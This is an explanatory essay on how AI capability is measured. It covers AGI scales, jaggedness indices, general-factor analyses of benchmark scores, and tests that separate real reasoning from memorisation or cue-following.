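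Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They say other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead, since a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Reynolds would publish totals under both sets of weights and treat a gap of more than ten points as a sign of a jagged profile. GPT-5's gap is seven points, so this rule would miss it even though its domain scores range from zero to ten, which is a good reason to look at the profile first.

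### Ten faculties and a sample of real people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a different list of ten faculties for Google DeepMind. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They don't list mathematics separately, and they propose measuring speed across all ten. Perception includes visual counting, so a system that miscounted mugs would lose marks there.

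Evaluators would first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Evaluators would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, evaluators would calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty.

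Burnell and colleagues say a system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, which is closer to how strongly human abilities are correlated, about one in eleven would be. A system that falls just below the median on one or two faculties may still have a more even profile than most people in the sample.

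So far the protocol is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems, and good tests are scarce for half the faculties. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that include language, social interaction, creativity, vision, and the handling of physical objects. Each scale has five levels with written descriptions, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. Experts placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level two or three on every scale. A minister can understand "level three in language" without knowing about benchmarks, but five broad levels will miss most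 of the unevenness within a domain, and the ratings rest partly on expert judgement.

The Levels of AGI, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduce a profile to a grade based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The grades start with "emerging", and a "competent" system must at least match the median skilled adult across most cognitive tasks. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update still put existing systems at "emerging". Others use the term "AGI" without any scale. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang specified no definition or test.

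### Whether tools and workarounds count

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out their rules and goals without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the test's organisers use for every company's models. AGI Society reports that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Evaluators have to decide whether the adapter is part of what they are testing.

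Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that stand in for a missing ability, and they argue that these workarounds can create an illusion of general ability. For example, models lack long-term memory but can take in very long texts, so developers give them their old notes at the start of each session. Developers also attach search engines to models that invent facts. The researchers add that long texts become expensive and unmanageable when a task runs for weeks.

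Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They care about what a system accomplishes, not how. But they acknowledge that if a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz tests its searching rather than its memory. At a minimum, they require that people in the comparison get the same tools. The whole system is the right thing to test for the manager with the contract, but someone who wants to know why it failed, or what will happen when the search engine is down, needs to examine the parts.

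Reynolds proposes distinguishing a useful aid from a contortion by taking the aid away gradually. In an invented example, two systems each score 80% on recalling facts. When evaluators first damage and then remove their aids, one falls to 70% and then 65%, while the other falls to 45% and then 20%. The first system has an ability that its tools improve, while the second depends almost entirely on its tools. The test would be easy to run on a real product.

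Reynolds also objects that most profiles record a single sitting, and proposes three measures of stability. The first is whether a profile keeps its shape. Evaluators would test all ten domains again under changed conditions and calculate the correlation r between the old and new scores. The index (1 + r)/2 runs from 0 for a reversed profile to 1 for one whose shape is unchanged. Because r would still be 1 if every score fell by half, Reynolds also reports the change in the average. The second measure is how much newly taught material a system retains after one, three and seven days. The third is whether its errors decline over repeated attempts with feedback.

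Retesting after a delay is of limited use by itself, because a model that stays fixed after training should score the same in a fresh session, apart from chance. A real drop would mean that the first test had relied on something in the earlier session, which is again the problem of memory storage. Profiles go out of date mostly because companies replace the models. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Less than five months later, Astra had reached at least 62.7%.

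### A single number for jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose an index for how far a profile departs from the human pattern. Raw scores won't do, because 41% may be poor on one test and excellent on another. They first convert each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the system is above or below the human average:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Here x is the system's score, μ is the average score of the people and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they differ. Some systems are so far beyond people at a few tasks that these would swamp everything else. The researchers therefore clip each z-score at a limit C, for instance 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across the N tasks:

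J = √[ Σ (z′ − m)² / N ],

where m is the average of the clipped scores. If a system is equally far above or below people on every task, J is 0. The highest possible value is C, for a system at +C on half of the tasks and −C on the other half.

The researchers' example uses two Google models from 2025 and two tests: the 15-problem American Invitational Mathematics Examination and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

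| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, which is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on visual reasoning. Its J is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91, so it has the smoother profile of the two.

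Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a J of 1.50, was much more uneven than a typical person, at least on this pair of tests. If people's results on the two tests were normally distributed and uncorrelated, the average person's J would be about 0.56, and any positive correlation would make it lower.

Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to measure the general jaggedness of either model. The human baselines also come from different groups. The mathematics contest is for strong students, whom the researchers treat as experts, while the baseline for the visual puzzles is people in general. Most adults would solve very few of the contest problems. If they were the baseline for mathematics too, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 there, and J would rise to about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

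The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score gives a z-score of only 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles. A model that got everything right on both tests would still have a J of about 0.47, even though it had shown no weakness on either.

J also doesn't show whether a system is strong in mathematics and weak in vision or the reverse. A user choosing between two such systems needs the separate z-scores.

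### Grading ability beyond the human range

Clipping hides differences among superhuman abilities. With a limit of 3, a system that is four standard deviations above people at coding and forty above them at chess gets the same score for both. If it is at least three above them at everything, J is 0 and the system counts as perfectly smooth, however uneven its abilities are. Percentiles have a similar problem, because a system can't outperform more than 100% of the sample. Morris and colleagues suggest setting the limit at a meaningful point, such as the 99.9th percentile of people, which is a z-score of about 3.1. This limit is less arbitrary, but it still hides the differences above it.

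For some tasks, human performance provides no scale for measuring an AI. Before November 2026, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years of trying. The human average and standard deviation are therefore both zero, so computing a z-score would require dividing by zero.

Open-ended scales avoid the ceiling by comparing systems with one another. Chess players have used one for decades. A program's rating depends on which opponents it beats, so ratings can keep rising after programs surpass every human player. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar approach to benchmarks. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162. Globaia notes that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. A lead of about 12 points doesn't show what the newer model can do that people can't, or in which domain. Scales based on human ability eventually reach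 levels that too few people can meet to serve as a comparison. By ADeLe's rule of thumb, an item at level 10 would be within reach of one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today.

Evaluators can also measure how efficiently a system succeeds. A model that solves nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3 can barely raise its score, but it can still learn to use fewer actions. AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

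Marking becomes a problem when no marker is as able as the system. The best solution so far is to set problems whose answers a machine can check. The Lean programs that certified the Riemann proof only needed to be good at checking steps, not at finding proofs. CritPt, a benchmark of research-scale physics problems, applies the idea to questions with a definite final answer. According to VentureBeat, its answers are hard to guess and can be verified by a computer.

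A mechanical check shows that an answer is right, but not how hard it was to find. We know the Riemann hypothesis is hard because people have long tried and failed to prove it. A new problem has no such record, so a system's success on it may be less impressive than it looks. Many superhuman abilities, if AI systems have them, would also be in work that no program can grade, such as interpreting Auden's poetry.

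### Whether human categories fit machines

AI systems have abilities with no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which senses distance with laser light, and the direct production of images. Language models also take in text without seeing or hearing it. This lets them skip the hardest part of reading but also causes odd weaknesses, such as trouble with spelling. A profile that lists only human abilities would leave out some of these abilities and misclassify others.

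Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, goes further and argues that applying the CHC model to language models is a category error. The main evidence is that two ways of marking the same answers gave contradictory results. On tests of stored knowledge, a program that accepted only exact matches gave every model 100%, while a language model acting as judge gave them between 25% and 62%. This looks more like a fault in the marking than evidence of a category error. Exact matching should give lower scores than the judge, because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In Reddy's own example, it fails a model that correctly names the capital of France in a full sentence.

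The CHC model provides better evidence for the objection. As Reynolds notes, it treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues made them two domains, and GPT-5 scored zero on one and four out of ten on the other. A single score for memory would have hidden the most striking gap in the profile. Other human categories may also combine abilities that are separate in machines, and evaluators who test only the broad category won't find these differences.

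Hendrycks and colleagues defend the use of human categories by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to model a test on. Burnell and colleagues reply that their list describes what a system should be able to do, whatever goes on inside it, and that they expect to revise it as AI systems develop new abilities.

These replies are good enough for asking whether a system can do what people can do, because that question is defined by the list of human faculties. They are less convincing when somebody wants to predict how a system will behave on a new task. A psychologist can infer a good deal about a person from a few memory tests because many thousands of earlier people showed the same pattern. An evaluator can't do this for a new AI system until somebody has checked that its scores correlate in the same way as people's. Burnell and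 colleagues accept that the link between faculties and practical work still needs evidence, and they insist that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the actual job. A company that wants help with contracts, for example, would need to test the system on contracts that contain scanned tables.

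## Whether scores on many tests reflect one general ability

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, contributed to all the scores. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many populations. If language models show it too, a few tests might predict how a model will do on the rest. But some systems can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still miscount mugs, which seems hard to reconcile with this pattern.

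### Finding a general factor in a table of correlations

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if people who score above average on one test tend to score above average on the other, and 0 if there is no such tendency either way. Suppose a large group of adults takes four tests, with these invented results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Memory for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
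| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory for numbers | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive. Spearman's explanation was that each score mixes general ability with something specific to the test:

z = λ · g + e.

Here z is a person's score and g is the person's general ability, both in standard deviations from the average. The loading λ is how strongly the test depends on g, and e is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If the e's of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations. For vocabulary, λ² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Using memory instead of shape puzzles gives (0.72 × 0.54) / 0.48, which is also 0.81. The other three loadings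 are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and multiplying the four loadings in pairs gives all six correlations.

Real data never fit this neatly, so factor analysis uses a computer to find the loadings that fit best. If the correlation between shape puzzles and memory were 0.70 instead of 0.42, a single factor could not account for it, and we would need a second factor shared by those two tests. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often shuffle each test's scores at random among the test takers and keep only the factors that are larger than those in the shuffled data.

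The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor explains. In the example this is 81% for vocabulary, 36% for memory and 58% on average. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, without separating what the tests share from what is specific to each. It gives 67% for the same table. A researcher who counted only the variation that the tests share would report 100%. Studies of language models have used all three kinds of percentage, so the figures they report are not directly comparable.

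### One factor, or two, or three

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a still larger share in a smaller sample. He used principal component analysis on 19 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, that had scores on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the 40 to 60% typical in people.

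This doesn't mean that language models are more general than people. Psychologists usually compare people of about the same age, while Krakauer's sample ranged from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's much stronger o1-preview. A sample that mixed five-year-olds with adults would also produce a very large first component.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the same method to a broader set, including tests of video understanding and computer use. The first component captured only about half of the variation in scores. A second, borderline component separated models that were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were at one end of this component, which is why it was named "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was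 at the other.

Krakauer also found a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not among the five core benchmarks. This is weak evidence that programming and difficult general knowledge are almost unrelated, because only nine models had scores on all six tests. MMLU-Pro is also recent, so the models that took it are mostly recent too, and recent models tend to score high on HumanEval. When nearly every model scores high on a test, the small remaining differences may correlate with very little.

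Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recounts that earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors behind models' test scores. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three factors in the results of 29 models on 34 tasks, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found two factors in a sample of 591 models. One was a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, and the other combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) kept three components for 77 models, but the first alone explained about 80% of the variation.

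These results conflict less than their different numbers of factors make it seem. Of the three factors from 2023, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Correlated factors can share a more general factor, as the broad abilities do in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Several of the 2023 tasks also tested only how well a model predicts text, and these formed a separate factor that a set of tests without such tasks would not have produced.

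Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 open models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. To test it, they predicted answers that they had held back. A single general factor predicted these well, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but adding the benchmark factors raised the score to 0.95.

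### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation on the five core benchmarks. Among seven released in the following six months, it accounted for 77%. For the period after that, he had only four models and four benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 64%.

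His explanation is that companies at first all used larger models and more data, which improved all abilities together, and then began to specialise, for example in programming or long chains of reasoning. The models still improved as the general factor weakened, with their average score rising from 59% to 80% between the first two periods.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A first component that explains 92% of the variance across five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.90, and one that explains 77% implies about 0.71. With only seven models, a true correlation of 0.8 could easily come out as 0.9 in one sample and 0.7 in the next. Higher average scores also leave less room for models to differ, which can lower correlations without any specialisation.

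Krakauer finds a further sign of specialisation in the correlations that remain after he subtracts the general factor. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he reads this as trade-offs in which gains in one skill come with losses in another. However, much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic. When all five tests have nearly equal weights, subtracting the factor is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities.

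The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Scores in competition mathematics and doctoral-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were those in school arithmetic and programming (0.53), but scores in school arithmetic and doctoral-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). This suggests that some models were relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures, though nineteen models are too few to be sure.

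### What a general factor does and does not show

A general factor describes differences between test takers. If every model were identical, their scores would not vary and there would be no factor to find, however general their abilities were. A large factor can also appear when none of the test takers has a general ability. Suppose ten companies each sell a bundle of a chess program, a translation program and a calculator that share no code. Rich companies buy the best version of each, and poor ones buy cheap versions. Scores at chess, translation and arithmetic would correlate strongly across the ten bundles, and factor analysis would find one large factor that measures the companies' budgets.

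Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That example is now out of date, because by November 2026 Claude was helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But we can't treat the newer result as evidence for the deep world without knowing how much separate work Anthropic put into mathematics.

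Psychologists have had the same argument about people. Some treat *g* as a real property of the mind or brain, such as processing speed. Others, following Godfrey Thomson in 1916, think that each test draws on many small processes and that scores correlate because tests share some of these processes. In that case, *g* would be a useful summary of the scores but wouldn't cause anything.

Language models' scores on different tests may be correlated for other reasons too. Krakauer notes that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers build new models with existing benchmarks in mind. Tests may also overlap in format or content. Hardy and colleagues found stronger links between questions from different benchmarks than any of their six structures could explain, and they suspect that shared features of the tests are partly responsible.

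One way to learn more is to check whether models' general ability predicts their scores on an unusual test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that neuropsychologists use on people: visual pattern puzzles, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. The models' average over the three had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But the benchmark average barely predicted how these ten models scored on the pattern puzzles in picture form, with a correlation of only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so we can't conclude that the two are unrelated.

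### Separating size from ability

A correlation between language models' scores on two tests could come from a confounder, such as release date or size, that affects both scores. In a primary school, for example, children with larger vocabularies can usually jump further because older children are better at both. Neither skill helps the other, and the correlation mostly disappears within a single class.

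Krakauer controlled for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Models that scored well for their release date on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others.

Kearns examined how far model size explains the tendency of scores on different tasks to rise together, measuring size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The data covered 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about dates. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its size, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted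 scores across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for some of the tendency, but most of it remains.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor found by ordinary factor analysis is illusory, a stand-in for size. That analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, and size explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences the abilities and the abilities influence the scores. Instead of one dominant factor, it produced two large ones, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%.

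But Kearns's new model both included size and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. A version with the S-shape but without size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of shape therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still account for what they have in common.

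Hardy and colleagues used models from the same public leaderboard and reached a different conclusion. After adjusting for model size, the type of training that followed initial training, and who submitted the model, they still found a general factor, and it rose reliably with size. Most of the benchmark-specific factors barely depended on size, with general knowledge the main exception. Skill at following instructions depended mostly on later training, and some of the training that improved it was associated with worse results on loosely structured reasoning problems. The adjustments mattered most for the highest-ranked models. When models were ranked by the general factor, only one of the roughly 40 in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%.

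Whether model size is a confounder depends on the question. If larger models are better at most things, removing the effect of size also removes some real differences in ability, just as comparing children only with their classmates hides how much they learn with age. A user choosing between a large and a small model needs to see those differences, but a researcher asking whether skill at mathematics comes with skill at law, regardless of size, should remove the effect.

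### One scale for all models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make practical use of the strong correlations by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that took both. The formula resembles those of item response theory, but uses a whole benchmark's average in place of single questions:

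score = σ(α · (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and the predicted score is 50% when C equals D. The researchers estimated the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts scores of about 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

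The formula works well given how simple it is. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variation on average. A model's capability on this scale also predicted its time horizon (METR's measure of how long a task the model can complete) better than most single benchmarks did. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of the same scale.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. If one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts that it will do better on every benchmark, so it can't represent two models that each beat the other at something. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A single C describes people even less well, because an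 average adult would need a higher C than a leading model to explain the mug results and a far lower one to explain the mathematics results.

The scale is also limited by its benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning and leave out much useful work. Because it uses averages, splitting one benchmark into two would double that benchmark's influence, even though no model had answered any new questions. The scale also does not account for speed or price.

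### How a general factor and a jagged profile can both be real

Suppose four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a law exam, and 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, in the same order, on a test of counting objects in pictures. The correlation between the two tests is exactly 1, so a single factor explains all of the variation in scores. If people average 70% on the law exam and 98% on counting, the best model is 20 points above them at law and 78 points below them at counting. The general factor can therefore be as strong as possible even when a model's abilities are extremely uneven compared with people's.

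Models can have both a general ability factor and jagged abilities because correlations ignore averages. Factor analysis tests whether models that are better at law are also better at counting, and the result doesn't depend on how badly they all count. Jaggedness, however, depends on how models compare with people on each task. Improvement along the general factor need not make the profile smoother, since each new model could gain ten points at law and five at counting for years.

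Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in 156 models. They also compared which versions of their three tests were hard for ten models and which were hard for people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had roughly the same order of difficulty as people. For the other eight, the order was nearly unrelated to the human one or reversed. In one version of the search for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when also given a text description that added no new information. The human group had only eleven people, but the gap between GPT-5's two scores doesn't depend on them.

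Even when the general factor is strong, models can still differ on individual tests. If the factor explains 75% of the variation in scores, the remaining quarter corresponds to half a standard deviation. On a test where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a model will typically score about 10 points above or below what its general level predicts. A buyer can therefore use a general score to draw up a shortlist, but not to find out which of the shortlisted models misread scanned tables.

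## Whether a high score shows understanding or a narrow shortcut

In the early 1900s a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for a trick in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans was usually right if he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and usually wrong if the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward to watch the hoof and, without realising it, straightened slightly when Hans reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they moved.

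More sums of the same kind would never have revealed that the horse was reading its questioners' posture. As long as every questioner knew the answer, a horse that could add and a horse that could read posture would have got the same marks. Pfungst had to arrange tests on which their marks would differ.

A language model's high score has at least four possible explanations. The model may reason generally, with methods that also work on problems unlike those it trained on. It may have a narrow skill that works on only one kind of problem. It may have memorised the items, or it may be using cues in the test, as Hans did. These explanations predict different results when evaluators change the test:

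| Explanation | Known problem, reworded | New problem of a familiar kind | New problem of an unfamiliar kind | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Right | Right | Mostly right | Right |
| Narrow skill | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Memorised items | Often wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right on known items |
| Cues in the test | Right if the cue remains | Right if the cue remains | Right if the cue remains | Wrong |

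A real model may reason through one item and remember the next, so a single score can have several explanations at once.

### Problems the model may have seen before

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. One check is to compare the model's scores on problems published before and after the data were collected. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites work by Jain and colleagues in which GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models did sharply worse on programming problems published after their cut-off dates. Such a drop suggests memorisation rather than general reasoning, unless the newer problems happen to be harder. Searching the training data for matching text is a weaker check, because it misses paraphrases. ADeLe's atypicality scale also addresses contamination.

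Another check is to change the surface details of a known problem. In October 2024, researchers at Apple altered the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and the models' scores varied. When they added an irrelevant sentence, some scores fell by as much as 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 models in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed the results. Both studies are dated, since they tested models from 2024 or earlier. The leading models of 2026 get nearly all ordinary school arithmetic right, so these problems are unlikely to reveal their weaknesses.

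Evaluators can make a much deeper change by keeping the subject and altering its laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes an invented world in which quantities in four different areas of physics all decay at the same rate per second. Three leading models had to work out the law and then calculate with it. Typically, a model named the decay correctly but then computed the answer from a standard relation, as would be expected if its skill were limited to ordinary physics. Claude found the law in four of its five trials, but none of the 15 trials passed every stage. The standard was strict and the sample small, so the result shows that leading models can fail in this way but not how often they generally do.

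### When the right answer is the cue

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of Pfungst's experiment on current models. Bad solutions to mathematics problems usually end in a wrong answer, so a model can mark them without following the argument, by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. The researchers removed this cue by pairing correct answers with faulty reasoning. They deleted a necessary step, shuffled the steps, took a needed fact out of the question, or replaced the argument with empty assertions.

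All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also correctly marked more than 90% of solutions in which the answer and the reasoning were both good or both bad. When the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, OpenAI's o1 from 2024 detected only 25% of the faults, GPT-5 detected 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, detected 83%. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to one solution that derived a number of trucks from a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited the student with an equation that the student never wrote.

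The researchers also tested 195 American adults, who solved 81% of the problems and noticed 75% of the faults. Fable 5 outscored them at spotting faults, although they had only the easier problems. But the gap between solving problems and spotting faults was smaller for people, at six points, than for any model, at eleven or more. Part of the gap may reflect how strictly one marks, since people also did little better than chance when a step was missing. However, everyone was instructed to penalise missing steps, and a lenient marker would have less reason to accept shuffled steps.

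To find the cause, the researchers looked inside four open models that showed the same gap. When they replaced the internal signals produced by a correct final answer with those produced by an incorrect one, the models' verdicts often flipped. So the correct answer was itself causing some of the approval, much as the questioner's posture caused Hans to stop.

### Puzzles that nobody can study for

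The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series to test skills that a system can't have memorised. In the first two versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The organisers keep the puzzles that count towards the prize private. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best competition entry in 2025 scored 24% on the second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in December 2026 was 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

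ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, replaces the grids with small games that come with no explanation. When it launched in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for leading AI. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% on the standard software. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that software and 100% with the adapter that preserves its reasoning.

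ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the tests behind the human figure of 100%, which involved about 500 members of the public. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, so people who gave up don't count. Astra's September version, with the adapter, needed 51.7% fewer actions on average than this favourably selected group.

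These results make memorisation an unlikely explanation, because the scored games are not public. A skill that works only on puzzles of this type is harder to rule out. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger got 13.33% on a public set with a program that contains no neural network. Neither system can do much else. A moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning, though nobody has shown that such narrow methods reach 90%.

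The way the stronger systems play is more persuasive evidence of understanding. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with an open model and no internet access. The agent tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Nobody had trained the model on the test games. ARC Prize found something similar in Astra's notes, which condensed each game into a shorthand of objects, controls and planned moves. Finding out how an unknown game works is a more general skill than knowing the answers to a set of puzzles. But ARC Prize does not call the result AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027 that will require new ideas.

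Success on one puzzle also doesn't guarantee that a model can keep applying the rule it found. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested 16 concepts, such as "above and below", with ten new grids for each rule. Stronger models did well on spatial relations and worse on comparisons between objects, and they often solved some of the ten grids but not all. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because a model that slips occasionally is more likely to do so at least once in ten grids than in one. The puzzles have been public since 2023, so models may have scored higher because they saw them in training.

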